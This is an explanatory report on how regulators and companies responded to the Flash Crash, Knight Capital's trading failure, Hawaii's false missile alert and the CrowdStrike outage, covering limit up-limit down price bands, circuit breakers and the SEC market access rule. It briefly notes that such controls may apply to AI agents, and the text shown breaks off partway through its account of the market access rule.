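# Regulatory reforms after the Flash Crash, Knight Capital, Hawaii's false missile alert and the CrowdStrike outage

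## What did the four failures have in common, and what can a rule change?

In all four failures, an automated system carried one action much further than anyone intended. The action was a sell order in the Flash Crash of 2010, a software deployment in the Knight Capital trading failure of 2012, a false missile alert sent to the public in Hawaii in 2018, and a security update in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Each reached a whole market, state or customer base before people could stop it. Regulators, members of Congress and the companies involved then changed some of the rules and practices that govern such actions. The same controls may be useful for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with limited human direction of each step.

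### The four failures

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *What Caused the Flash Crash* (Mother Jones, 2010) identified the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The selling spread to shares through linked markets and other traders' programs. Share indices already down more than 4% that day lost another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and CFTC. The disturbance in shares had mostly passed by 3 p.m., the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

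Knight Capital was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself. In late July 2012 it made an error when deploying new code to the system that routed its orders to exchanges. When the market opened on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders over 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's announcement of its case against the firm (SEC (2013)).

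On 13 January 2018, at 8:07 a.m., an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (HI-EMA) sent a live warning of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill. The warning went out through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which authenticates alerts and passes them to phones and broadcasters. A correction went out over the same channels 38 minutes later, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018).

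CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a faulty content update, which gives the software new detection data without changing its program code. Windows machines that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes after release, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, a Microsoft estimate that Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024) cite in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, and repairs took days.

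### Single-action propagation

Single-action propagation occurs when one action's effects spread through an automated system to many people, machines or trades before anyone intervenes. The origination point is where the action enters the system, such as Knight's order router, the alert terminal at HI-EMA, or the cloud service CrowdStrike uses to publish updates.

How far the effects go depends mainly on how fast the system works and how long people take to notice. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) contains a worked example. An algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes:

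1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million.

Less than two years later, Knight's router averaged roughly 1,500 orders a second, so the SEC had the speed about right. But it greatly underestimated the delay, which was 45 minutes at Knight.

In Hawaii and at CrowdStrike, the system that delivered the alert or update worked as intended. HI-EMA officials told the inspector general's staff that IPAWS had worked flawlessly, since its purpose is to reach many people in one area quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) similarly explains that software companies built channels for continuous updates to remove friction, and that these channels deliver a bad update as quickly as a good one. A regulator who simply slows these systems therefore makes them less useful.

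Two other kinds of failure need different remedies. One is a bad decision whose effects stay local. Most US airlines recovered from the CrowdStrike outage over the following weekend, but Delta kept cancelling flights, and Cho and colleagues report that the Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta alone. The update's spread explains why Delta's computers failed on the Friday, but not why Delta took longer than its competitors to recover. A limit on updates would not fix whatever slowed Delta's recovery.

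The other is a failure made of many independent errors. The DHS OIG found that Monterey Park, California, sent a live alert when it meant to send a test, that Georgia issued a confusingly worded storm warning, and that Pennsylvania's alert software gave staff no preview of a message. Better software and training would help with these problems, but limiting the reach of any one alert would not have made Georgia's wording clearer.

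The Flash Crash fits the definition least well. IPAWS delivered copies of one message, and CrowdStrike's cloud service delivered copies of one file. In 2010, by contrast, other traders reacted to a large order in a market that was already falling. How much of the drop that order explains is open to dispute.

### Five places where a rule can act

Suppose a payroll clerk at a company with 40,000 employees wants to email one colleague that his contract ends on Friday. The mail program autocompletes the wrong address, and the message goes to everyone.

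The company could have prevented this through *permission to originate*, letting only a few accounts write to the all-staff address. The clerk's email would then have bounced. In the stock market, the SEC's market access rule makes brokers restrict their trading connections to authorised persons. Market access is a broker-dealer's ability to send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue other than an exchange). For public alerts, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) permissions specify which types of alert an authority may send and to which area.

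A *pre-release check* is a test or approval that an action must pass before it leaves the origination point. The mail program might warn the clerk that 40,000 people are about to receive the message, or hold it until a manager agrees. Requiring the manager's agreement is a two-person rule, which means a second authorised person must confirm an action before it takes effect. Hawaii had no such rule for missile alerts, according to official findings quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Software can also do the check, as when a broker's system rejects an order priced far from the current quote.

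With a *staged rollout*, the mail server would deliver the message to 200 employees first and wait ten minutes, long enough for one of them to call payroll. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it didn't do this for content updates.

An *automatic halt* stops activity when it passes a preset limit, without a human decision. For example, a server might cut off any account that sends more than 1,000 messages in an hour. A kill switch cancels a system's outstanding actions and blocks new ones. Either such a limit or a person can trigger it.

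The last place is *recall*, which means cancelling, reversing or correcting an action after release. The company could delete the unread copies of the email and send an explanation, but employees who had read the first message would already have been upset for a few minutes. Stopping an action does not correct it for those it has already reached. HI-EMA cancelled the missile alert after five minutes, which kept it from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but the cancellation did not notify people who had already received the warning. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its update likewise protected computers that had not yet connected but did not restore those that had crashed.

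Permission and pre-release checks reduce the number of bad actions that get out, but they do nothing about one that passes. A staged rollout or an automatic halt can contain an action that nobody recognised as bad, so these two limit propagation more directly. They also add delay, which some systems can tolerate less than others. The government first designed IPAWS so that the president could warn the country within ten minutes. Sending a missile warning to a small trial group first would delay it for everyone else.

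### Who has authority over what

The SEC regulates broker-dealers and stock exchanges, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. The Flash Crash involved both agencies' markets because the sell program traded futures and much of the damage was in shares, so their staffs investigated it together (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

Responsibility for public alerts is divided among more bodies. FEMA runs IPAWS. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees the broadcasters and mobile carriers that deliver messages through the Emergency Alert System (EAS) on television and radio and through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) on phones. The alerting authorities, not FEMA or the FCC, decide whether to send an alert. These are the federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies permitted to use the system, and the DHS OIG counted 1,030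 of them in February 2018. FEMA's IPAWS office had 24 federal employees and could not tell whether a given flood warning was a mistake. HI-EMA did not need federal permission to send or correct its alert, but its officials asked FEMA for advice before correcting it.

No US regulator has general authority over security-software updates. Cho and colleagues describe federal agencies' duties towards the industries that CrowdStrike's update disrupted as coordinating risk management and reaching out to infrastructure owners. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for instance, put up a web page that sent affected users to CrowdStrike's instructions. Congress would have to act before anyone could regulate such software as critical infrastructure, according to a commentary in SC Magazine the week after the outage. Private lawsuits might substitute for a regulator, but Musser (2025)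 wrote in *Lawfare* that advocates of a federal software liability regime were still trying to define it.

### Six kinds of instrument

These differences in authority affect the form a reform can take, and the form determines whom it binds and who can undo it.

Congress can give an agency duties or powers by passing a statute. The IPAWS Modernization Act of 2015, for example, directed FEMA to set common alerting standards and to run training and tests. A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, so the senators' February 2018 proposal to make the federal government solely responsible for missile alerts did not itself change the law.

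An agency rule binds everyone in a regulated class, and the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before adopting it. One example is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which drew 47 comment letters. It requires every broker-dealer with market access to keep risk controls that act before an order reaches the market.

The industry can also write a plan and submit it to an agency for approval. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses in trading individual stocks. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, then filed a plan to replace the pauses with price bands, also called limit up-limit down. These bands set moving upper and lower limits outside which a US-listed stock may not trade. The plan became permanent only through its eighteenth amendment, which the exchanges and FINRA drafted and the SEC approved (SEC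 (2019)).

An enforcement order applies existing law to one party. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The order created no new duty for other brokers, although they could learn from the charges how the SEC interprets its rule.

FEMA has relied on a contract condition, the memorandum of agreement that an alerting authority must sign before it can use IPAWS. In February 2015 FEMA only recommended that software vendors let users preview and cancel alerts, and some did nothing. After the inspector general criticised this in 2018, FEMA agreed to write requirements for critical functions and training into the agreements.

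CrowdStrike's reforms were voluntary. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a House subcommittee that the company now releases content updates to larger and larger groups of machines (Meyers, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). Subcommittee members questioned him about testing and rollout (House Homeland Security Committee, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). A hearing can embarrass a company into keeping a promise, but CrowdStrike can still change its procedure again without any agency's approval.

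### The order of events

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2010 | SEC publishes the proposed market access rule | SEC |
| **6 May 2010** | **Flash Crash** | SEC and CFTC |
| 15 November 2010 | SEC publishes the final market access rule | SEC |
| 5 April 2011 | Exchanges and FINRA file the price-band plan | SEC |
| 14 July 2011 | Brokers must comply with most of the market access rule | SEC |
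| May 2012 | SEC approves price bands as a pilot | SEC |
| **1 August 2012** | **Knight Capital failure** | SEC |
| 8 April 2013 | Price bands begin operating | SEC |
| 16 October 2013 | SEC announces its order against Knight | SEC |
| February 2015 | FEMA recommends preview and cancel functions to vendors | DHS OIG |
| **13 January 2018** | **Hawaii false missile alert** | DHS OIG |
| 19 November 2018 | Inspector general reports FEMA's agreement to require critical functions | DHS OIG |
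| 11 April 2019 | SEC makes price bands permanent | SEC |
| **19 July 2024** | **CrowdStrike outage** | CrowdStrike |
| 24 July 2024 | CrowdStrike promises staged rollout of content updates | CrowdStrike |
| 24 September 2024 | Meyers testifies that staged rollout is in use | Meyers |

The SEC proposed the market access rule more than three months before the Flash Crash, out of concern about brokers who let customers send orders to exchanges with no checks at all. The crash gave the agency a vivid example for the final version, which it adopted substantially as proposed. Knight was the first enforcement case under the rule, but most of the rule had bound brokers for more than a year when Knight's router failed. The SEC had postponed one part, the limits based on a firm's credit and capital, but even that part applied from 30 November 2011, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers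 or Dealers with Market Access* (2011).

Price bands were a response to the Flash Crash. They took effect only after Knight's failure, but the exchanges and FINRA had filed the plan almost sixteen months before that failure. Hawaii's false alert also came after earlier efforts, namely the 2015 Act and FEMA's advice to vendors, which they had not followed. However, the inspector general found that missing software functions did not cause the false alert.

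## How did regulators limit sudden price moves after the Flash Crash?

Before adopting price bands, regulators and exchanges introduced a simpler trading halt for individual stocks. They then rewrote the rules on cancelling trades, banned a kind of placeholder quote, and made it easier to halt the whole market. Each change addressed a problem that had occurred on 6 May 2010.

### From a futures order to one-cent shares

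The investor that sold the 75,000 E-Mini contracts was hedging shares it already owned. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton valued the contracts at more than $4 billion. The investor could have sold them as a block, used a broker, or managed the sale itself, but it used an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint SEC-CFTC report, as quoted by Mother Jones. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were. This works well when high volume means that many people want to buy. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passing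 the same contracts among themselves. The algorithm counted those trades too, so it sold faster while prices were falling. It finished in about 20 minutes, selling an average of 3,750 contracts a minute.

Meanwhile, liquidity, the supply of people willing to trade near the current price, was disappearing. At the low point, waiting orders to buy E-Mini contracts were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, according to the joint report's executive summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange group that runs the E-Mini market, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

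Shares did not recover at once. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically after detecting unusual price moves, and some market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had withdrawn. Almost 8,000 stocks and exchange-traded funds traded that day, and many fell 5%, 10% or 15% before recovering. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 of them, were at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had cost about $40 that afternoon, briefly traded for a cent. This happened after the futures pause, which suggests that a halt in one market can help that market without protecting the ones linked to it.

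### The dispute over the cause

The joint report put the sell program near the start of the chain of events. CME objected that the orders were legitimate hedging, made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day, and stayed below 9% of volume while the program ran. It also said the market had turned pessimistic well before the first order.

CME's percentages understate the program's importance, because much of the 5.7 million contract volume came from firms that bought and sold repeatedly and ended the day holding few contracts. Waddell & Reed only sold, so other traders had to end up holding what it sold. According to the joint report, this was the largest one-day change in any trader's net E-Mini position since the start of the year. The timing is more favourable to CME's case, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the five-second pause and sold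 the rest while prices were recovering.

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun studied the high-frequency traders in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), using transaction records for the E-Mini from 6 May and the three days before. The most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which counts against the theory that they caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently. But these firms usually hold small positions for very short periods, so they were never likely to absorb a large, sustained sale.

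Another suspect emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Large fake sell orders can push prices down by making supply look greater than it is. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and his program had been active on 6 May, but it is harder to show that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

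Chilton concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit". He said sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the order arrived, and arbitragers (traders who profit from price differences between markets) then spread the disruption from futures to other venues. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single-cause account. The sell program probably made the fall worse, but how much worse is still unknown.

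Most of the reforms limited sudden moves in share prices, regardless of who was selling or why, so regulators did not need to settle what caused the crash before acting. A rule against algorithms that ignore price, by contrast, would have dealt with Waddell & Reed's order and few others.

### The first repairs

The exchanges and FINRA started with single-stock circuit breakers, which the SEC approved in June 2010. If a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every venue. At first, the breakers covered only S&P 500 stocks. The exchanges later extended them to almost all US-listed stocks, with wider thresholds for many of the added stocks.

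The weakness of this design was that somebody had to buy or sell at the bad price before the breaker could halt trading. A single mistyped order could also halt trading in a company whose shares nobody else had mispriced.

On the evening of 6 May, the exchanges also agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, a threshold they chose after the event. If a stock had been trading at $40, they cancelled a sale at $15 but not one at $17. Rules that the SEC approved in September 2010 set the cut-offs in advance. In an event affecting more than 20 stocks, for example, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price.

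Cancelling trades can hurt firms that supply liquidity. For example, a market maker might buy falling shares and immediately sell something similar to protect itself. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the market maker is left with only the sale and may lose money closing it. A firm that cannot predict which trades will be cancelled has a good reason to stop trading in a crisis.

From December 2010, exchanges also required market makers' quotes to stay within a set distance of the best current price, 8% for most large stocks during most of the day. The rule was meant to prevent the one-cent trades seen in the Flash Crash. Market makers already had to quote prices for both buying and selling, but some met the requirement with stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at $0.01, which they never expected anyone to accept. On 6 May, orders to sell at any available price used up the genuine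 bids and were filled at the stub quotes.

The last reform changed the market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all stocks at once. In 2010 they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and they did not trigger during the Flash Crash. In May 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds based on the S&P 500. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Share indices were down roughly 9% at their worst on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

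### How price bands work

Price bands replaced the single-stock breakers in stages from April 2013. They prevent a trade at a bad price instead of reacting to it. The current text of the plan is in Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), and its arithmetic is simple:

band = reference price × (1 ± percentage).

The reference price is the average price of the stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its closing price on the previous day. Tier 1 contains S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (funds and notes that trade like shares). Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

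| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40 has a lower band of $38.00 ($40 × 0.95) and an upper band of $42.00 ($40 × 1.05). A Tier 2 stock at the same price may trade between $36.00 and $44.00. Exchanges round the results to the nearest cent, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. A central data processor, which combines prices from all the exchanges, calculates and publishes the bands.

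The bands move with the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The processor keeps recalculating that average, but it changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, which is 40 cents here, and the current reference price has been in place for at least 30 seconds. If the average falls to $39.70, the bands stay where they are, but if it falls to $39.60, they move to $37.62 and $41.58.

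If a large sell order uses up every bid at or above $37.62 and the remaining sellers offer their shares at exactly that price, the best offer equals the lower band and the stock enters a limit state. The processor stops updating the bands. Buyers may still take the shares at $37.62, but nobody may trade below it. If buyers take all of these shares or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, normal trading continues with newly calculated bands.

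If sellers are still waiting after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a trading pause. Investors can post bids and offers but cannot trade on any venue. After five minutes the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock, normally with an auction that matches the accumulated orders at one price. The auction is exempt from the bands. If the auction price is $36.00, that becomes the new reference price, and the bands become $34.20 and $37.80. The stock has still fallen 10%, but buyers had five minutes before the auction to look for a reason and decide whether to bid.

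Trading in a stock can also stall without a limit state. For example, if the best bid is $37.50, below the lower band, and the best offer is $38.60, the processor marks the bid as non-executable, so anyone who wants to sell immediately has no buyer. The plan calls this a straddle state, and the listing exchange may pause trading but does not have to.

Several exceptions widen the bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3.00 or below, so the $40 Tier 1 stock may trade between $36.00 and $44.00. The percentage for a leveraged product in Tier 2 rises in proportion to its leverage, so a fund that aims to triple an index's daily return gets a 30% band. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening a stock, the percentages triple for the first 30 seconds of renewed trading.

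Because the reference price follows the market, a stock can decline slowly without triggering a pause. A stock that falls steadily by 1% a minute is usually about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it stays inside a 5% band and can lose nearly 10% in ten minutes. The drafters intended this because a lasting fall may reflect real news. The bands apply only to shares, not to E-Mini futures. They also do not limit the number of orders a broken program sends, which is left to controls at the broker.

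### What the studies found

The SEC (2019) relied on several studies when it made price bands permanent. The most direct test was *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (December 2017), in which three SEC economists, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, counted large price moves that quickly reversed. They reasoned that a price that plunges and then bounces back probably fell for lack of buyers, not because of news. Such reversals happened less often under price bands than before June 2010, when individual stocks had no market-wide protection. They also found some evidence that price bands did better than the single-stock breakers, although the SEC noted that this depended on the method.

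This before-and-after comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of the bands, because between the two periods the exchanges also banned stub quotes and changed their cancellation rules, and market conditions were different. The comparison with the single-stock breakers is fairer, because most of those changes were already in place, but the result was weaker.

The exchanges and FINRA submitted their own study, the Supplemental Joint Assessment, in May 2015. It found that days with six or more cancelled trade reports in a single stock were rarer under price bands than under the single-stock breakers or before those breakers existed. It also found that the bands had kept trades from occurring outside the permitted range. These findings confirm that trading venues enforced the bands, though some of this is true almost by definition, since a working band blocks the trades that exchanges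 would later have cancelled. More than 90% of limit states ended in under five seconds, so most contacts with a band never led to a pause.

For the smaller stocks in Tier 2, however, Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found more trading pauses and more cancelled trades under price bands than under the single-stock breakers. The SEC suspected that faulty reference prices at the start of the day were responsible. When a stock opened without a trade, the old method could produce a reference price far from the stock's value, and ordinary trading then hit the bands.

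The exchanges corrected this in 2016 with the plan's tenth amendment. A stock that opens with quotes but no trade now takes the previous day's closing price as its reference. Trading pauses then fell by more than 75%, according to Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*. The drop was largest in Tier 2 and in the first half hour of trading, as one would expect if the reference prices had been the problem. So most of the pauses in the plan's first three years probably did not protect investors.

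### Three bad days

On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Many of these securities paused several times because they reopened at a poor price and soon hit a band again. Pauses in exchange-traded funds also made it harder for traders to keep the funds' prices in line with the value of the shares the funds held.

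The exchanges responded with two more amendments, which took effect in November 2017. Other venues must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before they resume trading it. If the reopening auction does not produce a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range in steps. The exchanges told the SEC that the revised system had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018. But in 2019 they had not yet published a data analysis of the changes, and there had been no day like 24 August 2015 to test them.

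The market-wide circuit breakers were triggered on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The halts took effect and trading resumed each time, but they did not stop the decline, and the index closed about 12% down on 16 March. The breakers exist to give people time to think, so the decline does not mean they failed if investors were reacting to real economic damage. It is hard to tell from March 2020 whether the halts made prices more accurate, because nobody can observe the same days without them.

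The third case began at the New York Stock Exchange, which failed to run opening auctions for many of its listed stocks on 24 January 2023. A manual error involving its backup systems had caused the main system to start the day as if the auctions had already taken place. Some prices jumped or fell sharply, and price bands paused trading in dozens of stocks. The bands limited some of the damage, but they normally take their first reference price from the opening auction, which had not happened. The exchange still had to cancel thousands of trades afterwards, even though price bands had been in place for ten years.

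### Objections to halts

The basic objection to halts is that they stop price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what buyers and sellers think a share is worth. If a company announces during trading hours that its main product has failed, and its shares are now worth 30% less, each pause on the way down only delays the correct price and prevents holders who need to sell from doing so. The SEC accepts that there is a trade-off, since narrower price bands prevent more trades at absurd prices but also interrupt more normal trading.

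Trading can be interrupted without a pause. In a straddle state, a stock counts as open for trading, but someone trying to sell it may find no bid that the rules allow them to accept. A consultancy working for the SEC found more than 140 straddle states a day that lasted over five minutes. They were more common in small, volatile and thinly traded stocks.

Critics also warn of a magnet effect: as a price nears a limit, traders who fear being locked in may hurry to sell, which pushes the price to the limit faster. Most limit states are short, which is weak evidence against a strong magnet effect, since one that held prices at the band would produce long limit states. But a count of limit states doesn't show how many traders sold early because they feared a pause.

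The clearest defect was in the price bands' daily schedule. Until the 2019 reform took effect, the bands were twice their normal width from 9:30 to 9:45 a.m., to allow for volatile openings, and then halved. A $40 stock in Tier 1 could trade between $36 and $44 just before 9:45, but only between $38 and $42 just after. This left some previously acceptable quotes at or outside the bands, even if nothing had happened to the stock. According to a securities industry association's letter to the SEC, over 21% of all limit states and pauses occurred in the five minutes after the change. Those five minutes are little more than 1% of the trading day. Investment firms also said that the narrowing had slowed the recovery of prices on 24 August 2015.

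In April 2019, the SEC approved the exchanges' proposal to remove the wide bands at the opening. The exchanges' historical data suggested that, on an average day, the number of stocks entering a limit state would rise from 1.3 to 5.5, and the number of exchange-traded products from 0.5 to 1.4. The exchanges expected the actual increase to be smaller because traders would adjust their quotes to the narrower range. They later told the SEC that traders had done so.

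The same reform ended the doubling of price bands at the close for Tier 2 stocks above $3.00. For a stock with a $40 reference price, the doubled bands had allowed trades from $32 to $48 in the last 25 minutes. Hardly any trades had occurred at the prices that doubling added. The exchanges estimated that ending it would roughly triple the number of trading pauses at the close, but from a very low level.

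The SEC left one complaint unresolved. The rules for cancelling erroneous trades were separate from the plan and sometimes stricter than the bands, so an exchange could cancel a trade that the bands had allowed. The industry association asked that every trade inside the bands stand. The SEC said it would consider a change if the exchanges proposed one.

### Why the SEC rejected narrower bands for funds

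In October 2023 the exchanges and FINRA proposed a twenty-third amendment, which would have moved all exchange-traded products into Tier 1 except those based on a single stock. For most of the roughly 2,000 products in Tier 2, this would have narrowed the band from 10% to 5%. BlackRock and other large investment firms supported the change, arguing that a band twice as wide made little sense because the price of a fund holding many stocks is usually steadier than that of a single stock.

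The exchanges estimated that narrower bands would have prevented between $36.8 million and $711.1 million of trades during their study period. They said the price moved back within five or ten minutes in most of these cases, which suggested that investors had traded at poor prices. Some individual investors wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan. One of them, Alexander Kuchta, argued that trades would build up at the limits and cause sudden moves when trading resumed.

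The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024, mainly because the exchanges' statistics combined trades from all Tier 2 products. The SEC calculated in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) that 20 of these products accounted for 80% of the shares traded. The busiest were leveraged funds, some with more than $1 billion in trades a day. An average dominated by these funds is a poor guide to a small bond fund that trades a few times an hour.

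The measure of price reversals was also faulty. Suppose the best bid for a fund is $9, the best offer is $11, and someone sells at $9. Five minutes later, with both quotes unchanged, the exchanges' method would compare the $9 sale with the $10 midpoint of the quotes and count a $1 recovery that never happened. When the exchanges compared midpoint with midpoint instead, one estimate of how often prices reversed fell from 74% to 52%. Over such short periods a price is about equally likely to move either way, so 52% is close to what chance would produce. The exchanges pointed out that other versions of the corrected measure stayed above 60%, but these still combined all the products.

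The claim that the funds had low volatility had a similar problem. The exchanges had measured how much quotes changed from one second to the next. If a fund's quotes change once a minute, 23,010 of the 23,400 seconds in a trading day show no movement, so the fund looks much steadier than it is. The exchanges replied that even thinly traded funds have frequently changing quotes, but the SEC said they had given no evidence for this. Their later analysis used a better method but again grouped the funds together.

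The SEC found that the exchanges had not shown narrower bands would help investors, as the law requires of whoever proposes a change. It did not find that the bands would harm investors. For a thinly traded fund, the agency feared that news arriving between two trades would move the price by more than 5% and trigger an unnecessary pause. The case shows how hard it is to choose a threshold for thousands of different products, even with years of data.

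### Bands without pauses

Further filings in 2025 and early 2026 left the percentages for the normal trading day unchanged. The main recent change is longer trading hours at night, when one large order can move a price further because fewer people are trading. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the SEC allowed Nasdaq in April 2026 to extend weekday trading from 16 to 23 hours a day. The SEC had already approved similar plans at two other exchanges.

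On 5 August 2026 the SEC approved price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The exchanges expect the bands to start on 6 December 2026. The bands stay fixed all night and are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., to account for evening news. The lower band is 20% below the lower reference price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $40 and rises to $44 by 7:45 p.m., it may trade overnight between $32.00 and $52.80. For stocks that close at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, so a stock with both reference prices at $10 may trade between $7 and $13.

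These bands should rarely affect trading. The exchanges examined trading on Blue Ocean, a venue that already operates overnight, and estimated that the bands would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1% of volume. Blue Ocean already rejects orders 20% away from its own reference price, and the exchanges could not see those orders, so they used an 18% limit as a substitute. The true number could therefore be higher.

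Trading will not pause automatically at night. If a price reaches a band, trading can continue inside it, and the listing exchange may halt the stock until the overnight session ends. The exchanges expected too few buyers and sellers for a reliable reopening auction, and after 2015 they had reason to worry about restarting a stock at a bad price. They plan to study the first months of overnight trading and to propose bands that move in 2027.

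## Why did the market access rule not stop Knight Capital?

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012, but Knight had left the router without adequate controls. The rule requires brokers to catch a broken program's orders before they reach an exchange, which price bands leave to brokers. Its text covered most of what went wrong at Knight, but it relies on each broker, rather than the SEC, to design the controls, connect them to its trading systems and check that they work.

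### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered broker-dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, and each has an identifier that marks its orders. By 2010, many brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers trade under the broker's identifier. Some customers' orders went straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, and nobody checked them beforehand. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, but it might not know what the customer was doing. According to the SEC (2010), some brokers simply accepted customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

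Customers liked these arrangements because every check takes time and fast traders compete over fractions of a second. The arrangements could also be cheaper, and they helped customers keep their strategies secret.

Nearly everyone who commented on the SEC's January 2010 proposal supported its aim, but some argued that only naked access was dangerous and that the rule should leave out brokers' ordinary business. The SEC decided to cover all trading by brokers, including trading with their own money, because a malfunction or typing error can happen in any of it. The narrower rule would not have covered Knight's router. The SEC expected brokers to need few changes in their ordinary business because it thought most already had suitable controls, but Knight did not.

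Other commenters wanted exchanges to do the checking, so that all orders on an exchange would face the same test. The SEC allowed exchanges to add their own filters but kept the main responsibility with brokers. One practical advantage is that a broker can add up a customer's orders across every exchange, while each exchange sees only the orders sent to it.

Many firms also appeared unready early on. In 2010 the SEC believed that most affected brokers already complied or nearly did. It estimated that a firm would pay an outside supplier about $35,000 on average for the initial work, whereas two commenters expected costs of more than $1 million or $2 million a year. In spring 2011, three industry groups asked for more time to introduce limits based on credit and capital because many brokers did not have such controls, according to the Federal Register (2011). The SEC postponed these limits,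 and the whole rule for bonds and other fixed-income securities, until the end of November, which was still eight months before Knight's failure.

### What each paragraph requires

Paragraph (a) defines market access broadly enough to cover about 1,375 broker-dealers, by the SEC's estimate. Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker must have controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access, and it must keep a written description of them for examiners.

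Paragraph (c) lists specific controls, starting with financial limits. Under (c)(1)(i), a broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. Orders count toward these limits as soon as they are sent, even before they trade. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit who has bought $700,000 of shares and has another $250,000 in unfilled orders has $50,000 left. If the customer usually cancels most of its orders, the broker may count unfilled ones at less than their full value, but it must keep checking that its assumptions are accurate.

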